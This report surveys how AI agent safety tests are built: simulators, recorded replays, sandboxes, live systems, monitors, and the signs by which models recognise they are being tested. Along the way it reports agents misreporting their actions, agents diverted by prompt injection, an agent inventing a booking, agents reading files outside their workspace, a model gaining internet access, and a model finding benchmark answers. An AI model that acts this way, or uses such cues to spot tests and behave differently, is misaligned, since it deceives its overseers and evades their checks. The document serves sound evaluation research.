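ToolEmu used simulated tools for safety testing in 2023. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes 144 test cases covering 36 toolkits and nine types of risk. The toolkits imitate services such as banking, medical records and smart locks. The user's instructions are harmless but leave out something important.

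Each test case comes with notes on what the instruction omits and which actions would be risky. In the adversarial mode, the simulator uses these notes to set up situations where the agent is likely to fail. For example, if a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access to a building for a delivery, the simulator could return two contacts with that name. An agent that picks one without asking may let in the wrong person. Other language models then score the run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

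A failure rate from this mode applies to simulated situations that are difficult by design, not to ordinary use. The failures can still be realistic, and Li and colleagues cite a validation figure of 68.8% for them.

The adversarial mode can also favour some remedies over others. Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm. Average safety rose by 0.40 points, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But stopping early scores well when the simulator is set up to create trouble. In everyday work, many ambiguous requests would turn out well, so quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more.

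### OpenAI's simulator for coding agents

Williams and colleagues' simulator for coding agents starts from real sessions. A coding agent reads repositories, edits files and sends requests over a network, so its results depend on much more than the conversation. Rebuilding all of this exactly may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model work on the live systems could cause the leaks and deletions that the test is meant to predict.

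The team used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the coding agent Codex. All came from the part of the traffic for which the team had the complete code. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original sessions, GPT-5.5 produced a new final turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the tool results. The simulator had four aids:

| Aid | What it provides | After the new agent takes a different path |
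|---|---|---|
| The original trajectory | Real results for identical calls and a guide to similar ones | Covers fewer calls, and its later results may describe the wrong state |
| The codebase at the right commit, in a container | Real results of commands that need no network or outside system | Still works if the container keeps the agent's changes |
| A database of calls and responses from other sessions | Examples of what a tool's output looks like | Still shows the right format, but not the facts of this case |
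| Read-only access to network services | Actual information about outside systems | Does not include changes that the agent only appeared to make |

The container held a commit, which is a saved version of the code, along with files that the employee had not yet committed. The simulator could therefore run many commands for real and return their output. This avoids much of the guesswork that caused errors in *EnvSimBench*.

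The original trajectory also preserves failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulator without the recording might make every service work perfectly, removing the situations in which agents misbehave most.

But the original trajectory helps the simulator less once the new model takes a substantially different path. If the new agent deletes a folder that the old one left alone, the recorded listings still show the folder, as in a plain replay. Copying the recorded result was the simulator's best option before the paths diverged, but now it has to detect when that result is out of date, even if the tool call matches exactly.

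Read-only access to the real service has a similar limit. If the agent asks to delete a virtual machine, the simulator can report success without deleting anything. A later query to the real service will still show the machine running, so the simulator has to keep a record of the simulated deletion and change the answer to match. The service may also have changed since the employee's session.

### The discriminator test

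Williams and colleagues measured realism with another GPT-5.4 model, the discriminator. They gave it the opening of a session and two versions of the final turn, the original and the simulation, in random order, and asked it to pick the original. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picked the simulation.

Without the four aids, the win rate was 11.6%, so the discriminator was right 88.4% of the time. With all four, the win rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the discriminator could not tell the versions apart and had to guess. When the team tested the aids separately, each appeared to raise the win rate, and the benefits appeared to add up.

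AI agents rewrote the prompts for both models over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator harder to fool. This makes the result more informative than a test against a fixed and possibly weak discriminator. But GPT-5.4 played both roles, so if it is wrong about how a command works, it may write the wrong output as the simulator and then accept it as the discriminator. Using another company's model as the discriminator might catch such errors.

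An average win rate of 50% also doesn't guarantee that every simulation is convincing, because half could be obvious fakes while the other half look more real than the originals. To rule this out, a tester would need to see how win rates vary across kinds of task.

### Inventing the user and the tools together

Anthropic has handed development of Petri, an automated audit tool, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Petri usually has no real session to extend. An audit begins with a short instruction to the auditor, called a seed, for example to find out whether the target deletes other people's files without permission.

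In the process described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plans a scenario, writes the target's standing instructions, declares its tools and sends the first message as the user. By default, each tool is only a name, a description and a list of parameters, with no code behind it, so when the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The target then continues, and the auditor reads what it does and writes the next message or tool result. The exchange can run for up to 30 turns by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

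This is harder than extending a real session. An hour of real work on the shared server supplies folder names, file sizes, error messages and the user's writing style. The Petri auditor has to invent all of these and keep them consistent. Among n details, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so 10 details give 45 pairs and 50 give 1,225. What the user says can also conflict with what the tools return. If the user says that the disk filled up overnight, the file dates have to match.

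The auditor's purpose can distort the results too. OpenAI's simulator only has to predict what a tool would have returned, but the Petri auditor is also meant to draw out a particular behaviour. When the target looks for old files, the auditor may put the colleague's folder at the top of the list because that moves the scenario along, whereas a real server would list the folders in its usual order.

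The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. This removes the abandoned branch from the target's context but not from the auditor's. If the target deleted the folder in that branch, the auditor must now treat the folder as untouched, even though its own context still includes the deletion.

In Lim and Neo's comparison, the judge mistook sessions continued from a real opening for real ones more often than it did fully invented sessions, which supports the view that a real opening helps. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that vague seeds often led the auditor to fill in unrealistic details. The update added concrete names, places and background to the seeds. It also introduced a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and triggers a rewrite if the move seems implausible.

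These changes altered what the audits measured. Several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and judged that some targets had probably missed the opportunities for misconduct because these now came later and among more routine material. A lower score could therefore mean that the auditor had made the opportunities too hard to notice.

More detail also gives the auditor more to keep track of. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that giving auditors real prompts, tools and code made audits more convincing overall but slightly increased the number of inconsistent tool results.

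One remedy is to have the auditor invent less. Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools* shows how to connect an audit to a real database. When the target sends a query, the auditor runs it and returns the actual rows. If a query deletes a row, the next query won't find it. The auditor still invents the user and the rest of the scenario.

### How a false response changes the verdict

Suppose the agent on the shared server created a temporary folder earlier in the session. The folder contains a symbolic link, a small file that points to the colleague's dataset elsewhere on the disk. The agent deletes the folder with `rm -r`. On a real Linux server, this removes the link but not the dataset. A simulator might leave the dataset out of the next file listing, as if it had been inside the folder. The listing would look normal, and a judge would probably conclude that the agent had deleted the colleague's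 dataset.

The opposite error can hide real harm. Suppose the agent copies its results into the colleague's backup folder with `rsync`, a program for synchronising files, and adds the option `--delete`, which erases everything in the destination that is missing from the source. On the real server, this would erase the colleague's backups. A simulator might report a successful transfer and list the new files beside the old ones, so a judge would see a routine copy.

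A judge could ignore the simulated outcome and assess only the command and the information the agent had when issuing it. That would clear the agent in the first case, because it deleted only its own folder. In the second case, the judge would have to interpret `--delete` more accurately than the simulator did, which is unlikely if the same model is used for both.

The two errors do not simply cancel out. Let p be the true share of sessions with harm, α the share of harmless sessions in which the simulator invents harm, and β the share of harmful sessions in which it hides the harm. The measured rate is:

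p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

If the true rate p is 1%, α is 1% and β is 50%, the measured rate is 1.49%, and about two thirds of the apparent harm never happened. With the same α and β, a model with twice the true rate, 2%, has a measured rate of 1.98%, which is only about a third higher.

### Convincing but causally wrong

A simulator tuned to fool a discriminator might get better at writing believable output without getting better at working out what a command does. *EnvSimBench* shows that a model can have one ability without the other, since GLM-5 nearly always wrote the right response to the five-change calls but almost never produced the right state. Petri's realism classifier has the same weakness, because it would rate the false listings in both server examples as plausible.

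The discriminator can detect a contradiction only if it appears in the transcript. If the simulator wrongly outputs that the colleague's folder has a backup and nobody checks again, no later response will expose the mistake. If the new agent makes a call that the old one never made, the original session contains no real response to compare with the simulated one, so the discriminator can assess only whether the simulated response seems plausible.

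There are good reasons not to dismiss OpenAI's simulator on these grounds. The tuning changed only the prompts, which leaves less room for learning tricks than training the model would. The container and the read-only services also supply facts, not just style. The easiest way to produce convincing output is to run the command in the right version of the code, which is also how to produce correct output.

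Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 redo turns from its own real sessions, this time with simulated tools, and found similar rates of misaligned behaviour. This is stronger evidence than the win rate because the forecasts are about these rates. However, similar overall rates can still hide errors in opposite directions, and a model repeating its own sessions is likely to stay closer to the recording than a new model would.

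How much causal errors matter depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose that 30% of the folders agents delete in real use have no backup, and that the simulator reports a missing backup 30% of the time, more or less at random. The simulator may be wrong about many individual folders and still give a fair estimate of how often deletions are permanent. But it could not show whether a particular agent would have destroyed a colleague's only copy of a folder. It would also mislead a tester checking whether careful agents choose safer folders, because random answers would make every agent's choices look equally risky.

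The win rate alone is therefore weak evidence that simulated consequences are correct, especially after the new agent leaves the recorded path. Testers could check this more directly by running a sample of the calls made after that point in a sandbox that starts from the same state, then comparing the changes with what the simulator reported. This is fairly easy for commands that affect only local files. For a cloud service or a company database, testers would need a disposable copy or an account on the real system.

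## Testing on real systems

A container with a real Linux system runs the actual commands, so `rm -r` and `rsync --delete` affect the colleague's files exactly as they should. A simulator has to predict those effects and might get them wrong.

### What real software adds

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) contains 356 tasks built around real tools. Each task comes in a container where the agent has a Unix shell, a file system, a Python interpreter and a web browser. The websites are local copies of GitLab, the file-sharing program OwnCloud and the project tracker Plane. Unlike the tools, the people are simulated. Language models play the colleagues and customers, some of whom try to talk the agent into something it should refuse.

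One task includes a script that deletes files with `rm -rf`. The agent sees what the script does only if it opens it, and most of the models ran the script without opening it. A simulator would have had to read the script and work out which files it removed, whereas the shell just ran it.

All the programs in a container share one state, and the agent can run into problems that nobody scripted, such as a failed login or an unexpected redirect.

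Testers can inspect a real system's state after a run. *OpenAgentSafety* uses a short program to check for a particular harm, such as the deletion of a protected file. GPT-4.1 also judges the trajectory, because a failed attempt may leave nothing for the program to find. But in 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model, the judge rated a run safe although the program had found real damage, often in tasks about security or credentials.

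Inspecting the system can also contradict the agent's own account. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 117 dangerous requests on an Ubuntu system. One language model judged from the agent's words alone whether the agent had complied. Another read the output of inspection commands, such as one that reports whether the firewall is on. Across six models, the agent refused in words but had carried out the act in 2.9% to 4.8% of cases. In another 4.6% to 6.0%, it claimed to have done something it had not done.

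Possible labeling errors make these figures less certain. When people checked 351 cases, they disagreed with 4.0% of the labels for the agent's words and 2.0% of the labels for the system's state. Zhang and colleagues argue that the 2.0% is too small to explain a total mismatch of 8% to 10%. But an error in either label can create a false mismatch, so the two together could account for more than half of the total.

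Real software takes longer to set up and run. According to Li and colleagues, an evaluation takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu's simulated tools and about 8 hours in a real sandbox. That difference may help explain why so few of the benchmarks they surveyed use containers.

### Snapshots, resets and rollback

If an agent deletes a colleague's folder in one run, the next run on the same machine starts without it. Testers therefore restore the starting state between runs, which makes the environment repeatable without a recording.

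A container starts from an image, which is a read-only set of files. The system keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer on top of the image. To reset the container, the tester discards that layer and starts again from the same image. This restores the files but not the programs that were running, so if a test depends on a half-finished job, a script has to start the job again.

A snapshot of a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, can include the contents of memory as well as the disk, so programs resume where they stopped. A tester could let an agent work for an hour, save the machine just after the agent lists the colleague's folder, and run 50 continuations from that point. If ten of them delete the folder, the estimated rate is 20%, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Every copy of the machine has the folder's actual contents, unlike a simulator that continues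 a recorded session.

Testers can also undo changes one at a time. *LITMUS* gives each case its own rollback instructions, such as turning the firewall back on. This works on a machine that nobody can copy, but it undoes only the changes the tester foresaw. If the agent was asked to stop the firewall and also edited a settings file, the edit may carry over into the next case.

The rollback commands can fail too. In the human check of three logs, each covering 117 cases, rollback failed in three or four cases per log. If a firewall stayed off, the tester could blame the next agent for switching it off, unless they had checked the state beforehand. Zhang and colleagues inspect the system before and after the agent acts.

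No reset reaches beyond the sandbox. Let x be the state inside it and y the state of everything else. A reset does this:

(x, y) → (x₀, y)

A reset restores the systems the tester controls but not anything outside them. If the agent has emailed a customer, restoring the mail server removes the message from the agent's outbox but not from the customer's inbox. Outside changes can also affect the next run if the agent can see them, such as new prices on an outside website. Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoid both problems by hosting their websites locally.

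### Local servers described as live

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) train agents on 20 servers with 343 tools, which they describe as live environments. The servers cover services such as banking, email, shopping and smart-home devices. Each server runs as a local program and connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol. It keeps state, so a transfer changes the account's balance and a later payment may fail for lack of funds. Each training run has its own session, which other runs cannot affect, and a reset restores the same starting conditions.

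Abdelaziz and colleagues use "live" to mean that the server executes each call when the agent makes it, instead of looking up a stored response. No real money or customers are involved, so this report classes the servers as mock services with state. The protocol doesn't determine whether a service is mock or real, since *MCP-Universe* uses the same one to reach Yahoo Finance.

A mock bank cannot reproduce an unknown fault in a real bank's software, which limits what a tester can conclude from it. Separate sessions also remove interference from other users. This helps in training, but it leaves out part of the risk of working on a shared server, where a colleague may move files while the agent is working.

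One of the paper's techniques would be useful in safety tests. Before writing a request, its system checks the server for existing accounts, files or other items, and uses only those. Without this step, a request might refer to a folder that doesn't exist, and the agent would receive an error and never have a chance to delete anything.

### Agents that fail before they can do harm

Even when the folder exists, an agent may not get as far as the dangerous decision. The probability of harm in a run is the product of three factors:

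P(harm) = P(reach) × P(attempt | reach) × P(complete | attempt)

Here "reach" means that the agent gets to the point where it could do harm. A low harm rate is evidence of good judgement only if the agent declines to act at that point, because an agent that cannot log in or finish what it starts can also have a low harm rate.

*OpenAgentSafety* gives rough estimates of these factors for seven models from 2024 and 2025:

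| Model | Did not reach the risk | Unsafe according to the judge | Harm found in the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 62.2% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 72.7% | 32.3% |

The last two columns cover only runs that reached the risk. By the judge's count, o3-mini was the least safe model, but ranking the models only by the damage in the final states would make it the safest and GPT-5 the most dangerous. A likely explanation is that o3-mini often started something harmful and failed to complete it. However, the state check also misses verbal harm, such as an abusive message, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure skill alone.

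The judge made many mistakes. On a sample of GPT-4o runs, it classified 42% as never having reached the risk, while human reviewers put the figure at 21%. It often treated an error message as a sign that the agent was stuck when the agent had carried on. Among the runs that the reviewers thought had reached the risk, they rated 90% unsafe, while the judge rated only 45% unsafe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their unsafe rates as lower bounds.

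*WASP*, the prompt-injection benchmark that runs on clones of GitLab and Reddit, found an even larger gap between how often agents started following an attacker's instructions and how often they achieved the attacker's goal. The attacker's text might tell an agent to delete the user's project when the user only wanted a comment posted. A language model judges whether the text diverted the agent from its task, and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Depending on the model and setup, attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but fully succeeded in at most 17%. One setup with OpenAI's o1 reached both maximums.

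Many of the diverted agents failed to finish the attack because they clicked on the wrong things or drifted back to the user's request. *WASP* calls this "security through incompetence". If an agent as easy to divert as o1 could finish every attack it began, the success rate would rise from 17% to 86%.

Agents can become more skilled without becoming less safe, because training can also make them harder to divert. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public competition to attack agents, found that a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability. Two of the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out harmful actions in only 1% to 3% of cases. But skill also brings some risks. In 12 safety cases in *LiveClawBench*, safety did not rise steadily with task performance, and some capable agents caused harm by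 doing too much, such as gathering private information from several services or changing files they should have left alone.

Newer models also resist *WASP*'s fixed attacks more often, so the benchmark is a weaker test of them. *ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a way to restrict what browser agents can do, therefore replaces the model in part of its test with 12 scripts that carry out *WASP*'s attacks on GitLab directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. This tests whether the restrictions stop an attack, even one that a model would refuse or fail to carry out.

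### Attempted and completed harm

An agent can also fail to do harm because the environment stops it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) studies this with a simulated bank written in Python. The bank's rules forbid any single transfer above $1,000, as well as splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. The permissive version of the bank lets a forbidden transfer go through and records it, while the blocking version intercepts it. The model gets the same instructions in both versions.

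Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it often tried to break them, particularly in tasks that required arithmetic before the transfer. In these tasks it attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time in the blocking version and completed one 41% of the time in the permissive version. Account balances alone would not have revealed the attempts in the blocking version.

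Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. Their design doesn't support that conclusion, because the 41% comes from the version that blocks nothing. Some transfers may have failed for other reasons, or the model may have behaved differently in the two sets of runs. One published example suggests the second explanation. When asked to move $2,000, the model tried a single transfer in the blocking version and two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive one. It chose these actions before the bank had blocked or allowed anything, so the blocking cannot have caused the difference.

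The experiment gives little evidence of the size of the gap, and its models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, are far behind current ones. It still shows why testers should count attempts as well as outcomes.

Blocking an action prevents the tester from seeing what would have happened if it had succeeded. If a deletion on the shared server is blocked, the tester can't tell whether the agent would have noticed its mistake, told the colleague or gone on to the next folder, or how much damage the deletion would have done. A block also stops only the actions its programmer anticipated. For example, a rule that checks each transfer against the $1,000 limit would allow a larger payment split into two transfers under the limit, and would record no attempt to exceed it.

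If the tester lets the action succeed, the test doesn't show how the agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might stop and ask, or look for another way to delete the folder. A tester who can save the machine's state just before the deletion can allow the command in one copy and refuse it in another, so that both continuations follow from the same decision.

How testers count attempts also matters. An agent that tries the same blocked deletion five times has made five calls but attempted only one harmful action. Counting runs with at least one attempt keeps repeated attempts from inflating the rate, and testers can measure retries separately.

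### The case against live testing

A test on the live server would show the full consequences of a deletion, but somebody would lose their files. Such losses are unavoidable when testing for rare failures on a live system. If an agent destroys a colleague's work in one session out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Over those sessions, the agent would destroy three colleagues' work on average.

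An isolated test can also become a live one by accident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. That would limit a long series of harmful actions, but an agent can delete a folder in much less time. Without live access, any practice these models get on web tasks during training must use a substitute for the web, so the quality of the substitutes matters more.

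Tests on real systems can affect people who have not agreed to take part. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how agents that search the web respond to unreliable pages. They rejected manipulating real search rankings to promote such pages, because ordinary users could also have found the pages and been harmed. In one case they describe, a developer lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page.

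Live sites also change between tests. Huang and colleagues graded the same answers again and measured a 7.6-point fall over 30 days, which is large enough to hide a real difference between two agents.

The open web may contain the answers to the test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a Claude model taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, had in some cases identified the benchmark and found its answers. In a safety test, an agent could similarly find a description of a trap set for it later in the test.

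### Between a sandbox and a live system

Dong and colleagues combined real and invented search results to test search agents. The agent sends an ordinary query to a real search engine, and the test program adds one invented page to the results before the agent sees them, so nobody else encounters the page. The researchers also stored and reused the search results so that different models saw the same ones.

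The invented page led GPT-4.1-mini to give an unsafe answer in 90.5% of trials in the simplest setup, and in 57.4% in a setup that let the model search repeatedly and compare sources. These rates cover only agents that have already encountered a bad page, and Dong and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often agents fail in real use. They also kept only test cases that had misled a weaker model, which probably makes the rates higher than for a random selection of bad pages.

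Read-only access lets an agent look at a real system without changing it. On the shared server, the agent could see the actual folders, owners and dates, and the server itself would refuse any attempt to delete something. Read-only access has the same blind spots as other forms of blocking. Reading can also cause harm. Some of the attacks in *WASP* tell the agent to open a web address that contains private information, such as the title of the user's last message. Requesting the page sends that information to the attacker, so a tester also has to limit which addresses the agent can visit.

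A test account lets an agent make real changes to a real system. The tester opens an account with a cloud provider, fills it with disposable files and machines, and gives the agent control of that account alone. If the agent deletes a machine, the provider's own software handles the request, with its usual permission checks, delays and faults. The provider may offer no way to restore the whole account afterwards, so repeating the test can take a lot of work. The agent can still email strangers or use up a shared resource unless the tester restricts the recipients and sets spending limits.

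Some behaviour appears only when real people give an agent real work. Developers can introduce an agent in stages, starting with their own staff. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. By monitoring staff use, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted folders on the wrong virtual machines. This did real damage, but inside the company, where staff could report it.

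The harm a stage allows depends heavily on the monitor. Suppose the monitor detects each harmful session independently with probability d, and the developer stops the trial at the first detection. The expected number of harmful sessions, including the detected one, is then 1/d. This is two sessions if the monitor detects half of them, and ten if it detects a tenth.

A trial with no alarms is also weaker evidence of safety when the monitor misses harmful sessions. If a perfect monitor raises no alarm in 10,000 sessions, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the monitor catches only half of harmful sessions, that limit rises to about 6 in 10,000, and if it catches a tenth, the limit rises to about 30 in 10,000.

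## Signs that a world is recorded or simulated

A recorded or simulated environment has only the history that the tester captured or invented, so an agent that looks for old logins or half-finished jobs may notice that they are missing. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognizes that it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

A detail gives a test away only to the extent that it is more common in tests than in real use. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

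odds(test | detail) = odds(test) × P(detail | test) / P(detail | real use)

Suppose that one session in 100 is a test, and that an error message appears in 10% of tests and 5% of real sessions. The message is twice as likely to appear in a test, so an agent that sees it should raise its estimate of the chance that it is in a test from 1% to about 2%. If a list of accounts named "user1" to "user4" appears in 10% of tests but only one real session in 10,000, it is 1,000 times as likely to appear in a test, and seeing it should raise the estimate from 1% to 91%.

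### Clocks, names and identifiers

Habdank (2026) provides an unusually full list of signs that a world is simulated in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, where language models run the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat. In early runs, agents worked out that the habitat was a simulation. Habdank collected the reasons from their reports and used them to correct the habitat.

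Several of the reasons concerned time. On the first shift every equipment reading was zero because the plant had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked." Sensor timestamps counted up from zero instead of showing a calendar date, and two readings taken during one shift had the same timestamp. Habdank now runs the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent arrives, uses ordinary dates and moves the clock forward slightly with each tool call. The last fix may leave a subtler sign, because an agent that thinks for a long time between two readings will find that the clock has barely moved.

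Another sign was the crew's placeholder names, which Habdank replaced with those of living astronauts. One agent recognised the simulator, a program called BioSim, from its sensor names and style of reporting. Another read files outside its workspace and found material labelled as a test. The simulation also had defects. Crew members briefly vanished from their compartments, and some displayed units did not match the controls.

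These signs come from invented details. A recording of a working plant would have contained real dates and names. Invention also explains the identifier in Lim and Neo's Continuation Audits that Kimi K3 thought looked like a "fake mocked value." Identifiers are hard to invent because many have a hidden structure. The version-control program Git, for example, computes the name of each saved version from its contents. A simulator that makes up a plausible name will almost certainly get it wrong, and an agent with a real copy of the code could check.

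*Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, gives its simulator written rules to prevent inconsistencies. The same arguments must always produce the same identifier, two items that share an identifier must not contradict each other, and an arrival must come after the departure. The rules show which errors the designers expected, which is weaker evidence than a case in which an agent noticed one.

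### Tools that behave unlike the originals

Models learn how many real tools work during training, so a substitute can look wrong even when it works. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a simulated GitHub search that did not support common syntax such as "user:dev_user". Agents often used GitHub's real conventions anyway. Some agents in the exercise also recognised that their environment was simulated, although the paper does not attribute this to the search tool.

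Building a mock service that gets such details right takes a lot of checking. *ClawsBench* (2026) imitates Gmail, Slack and three other office services, and compares the imitations with responses saved from real accounts. This revealed 11 recurring classes of bug and 65 quirks of the real interfaces. Leaving out those quirks might make a mock easier to recognise, even if it is more sensible than the original.

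The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea took similar care in a joint test of 12 everyday tasks, such as handling refunds and welcoming new employees. Baek, Noh and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* how they adjusted timestamps to fit each story and masked local web domains and file paths. Agents rarely remarked that the setting was artificial, and only in one task, booking a flight through a browser. In one run, the site rejected a card, and the agent concluded that it was on a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. In another, the booking site did not open, and the agent decided to simulate the booking "since this is a demo/test environment" and made up the reservation details. Real websites also reject cards and fail to open, so neither event was good evidence of a test.

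In about 5% of the Singapore runs in the joint test, the model playing the user began to act as the assistant, for example by offering to find the meeting notes itself after the agent had finished the task. Few real employers would do this, so it could be a sign that the user is simulated, but Baek and colleagues do not report that it made any agent suspicious.

### Worlds that are too tidy

A substitute environment can also be recognizable because it lacks the flaws of a real one. Kissane and colleagues examined a judge model's reasoning in cases where it had correctly distinguished an automated audit from a real coding session. One reason was that the audit was "too clean". This reason appeared much less often when the auditor had real codebases to work from.

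A lack of errors can be a sign that an environment is simulated. If 80% of hour-long real sessions contain at least one tool error and a simulator never produces any, then by Bayes' rule, an hour without errors multiplies the odds that the session is a test by five. A recording can also lack errors if the recorder stores only successful responses.

The wording of the task is another sign. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from ordinary ChatGPT use, and its reasoning relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. More realistic clocks or error messages would not have hidden these signs, because they were in the user's request.

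### What a recording might give away

A recording starts out accurate, so its characteristic fault is being out of date. An agent that sees a system date in December but finds no file newer than March might conclude that nobody uses the server or that it is looking at a copy. Login tokens in a recording will have expired. If the agent deletes a folder and a replayed listing still shows it, the folder would seem to have come back by itself.

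These stale-world artifacts (details that are out of date or inconsistent because someone recorded or invented the environment) follow from how replay works. However, there seems to be no documented case of an agent noticing one and concluding that it was in a replay, possibly because a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training. If the recording was made after that, and nothing in the session reveals today's date, the model has nothing to compare the old dates with.

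| Sign | Usual origin | Evidence that models notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock that starts at zero or stands still | Invention | Agents in the lunar habitat reported it |
| Placeholder names and made-up identifiers | Invention | Habitat agents and Kimi K3 remarked on them |
| Missing features or quirks of a familiar tool | Invention | Testers found the faults, but no clear case links them to suspicion |
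| Session without the usual mess | Invention, or a recording that leaves out errors | A judge model gave it as a reason |
| People or files that change without cause | Invention, or a replay that ignores the agent's changes | Habitat agents reported it in a simulation; only a hypothesis for replays |
| Dates that disagree | Staleness | Only a hypothesis for replays |
| Exam-like request | The tester's choice of task | A detector model relied on it |
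| Rejected card or unreachable site | Tests and real use alike | Agents in the joint test took it for a sign of a test |

### Suspicion of the world and suspicion of the task

An agent may think a website is a demonstration without suspecting that anyone is checking its honesty. *Why did my model do that* distinguishes simulation awareness, in which the model notices only that its surroundings feel artificial, from evaluation awareness proper, in which it infers that someone is testing it for a particular property and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The remarks about the flight-booking site are examples of simulation awareness.

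Models can also suspect a test without saying that their world is simulated. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, used visibly artificial camera images, yet the models rarely remarked on the simulation. They voiced suspicion of a test more often, in 19% of hazardous episodes with visible reasoning when they gave a single response and in 6% when they acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the figures may not apply widely.

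Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from unconvincing surroundings, such as odd tool responses or an unnatural user, while task-driven awareness comes from the request. For example, a model told to help replace itself may suspect a test even on a real computer.

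To separate the effects of the task from those of the environment, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute started with their own staff's Claude Code sessions. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the researchers ran these ordinary tasks through their test scaffolding, a version of Petri with a system prompt and tools modelled on the real product. They could then compare real tasks in a simulated environment with the original sessions and with tests that gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research.

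Let p be the rate at which a model classifies sessions as tests. The difference between the sabotage tests and real use splits into two parts:

p(sabotage, scaffold) − p(ordinary, real) = [p(ordinary, scaffold) − p(ordinary, real)] + [p(sabotage, scaffold) − p(ordinary, scaffold)]

The first bracket holds the task fixed and changes the environment. The second holds the environment fixed and changes the task.

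The environment contributed little to the models' ability to recognize tests. When three Claude models compared an ordinary task in the scaffold with a real session and had to say which was the test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could still easily pick out the sabotage tests, often explaining that the situations were more sensitive and high-stakes than those in the real sessions.

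The comparison is incomplete because nobody has a collection of real sessions with sabotage opportunities. An auditor has to invent more for a dramatic story than for a routine bug fix, so some of the awareness that seems to come from the task could come from a less convincing environment. All the real sessions also came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judging model produced its own test sessions, so the two sets differed in the agent's style as well.

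Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more likely to recognise a simulation. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used an internal version of Petri at the same institute. They left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

### Three ways to measure awareness

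The most direct way to measure an agent's suspicion is to have a second model read what the agent wrote, including its reasoning where available, and flag any suggestion that it might be in a test. A positive result is informative because nobody suggested the idea to the agent. A negative result is much less informative, because an agent can suspect a test without writing it down, or write it where the tester cannot look.

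In the lunar habitat, how often agents mentioned simulation depended on which text was searched. After the corrections, the agents' shift reports contained the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated" in only three of 672 episodes, and none of those three agents claimed to be in a simulation. The corrections had worked by that measure, but Habdank also searched the reasoning traces that some models return. In the traces from the first six shifts, before anything unusual had happened, Grok 4.7 used such words in 54 of 72 episodes, nearly always on the first shift. GPT-6 Luna did so in 25 of 74, and GPT-6 Astra in 1 of 33.

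The count is crude, since a model may call something a simulation when it is only reasoning about how the plant works. Still, an agent could have good reason to doubt the setting even if every flaw in the simulated habitat were fixed, because it is asked to keep four people alive on the Moon, where nobody lives.

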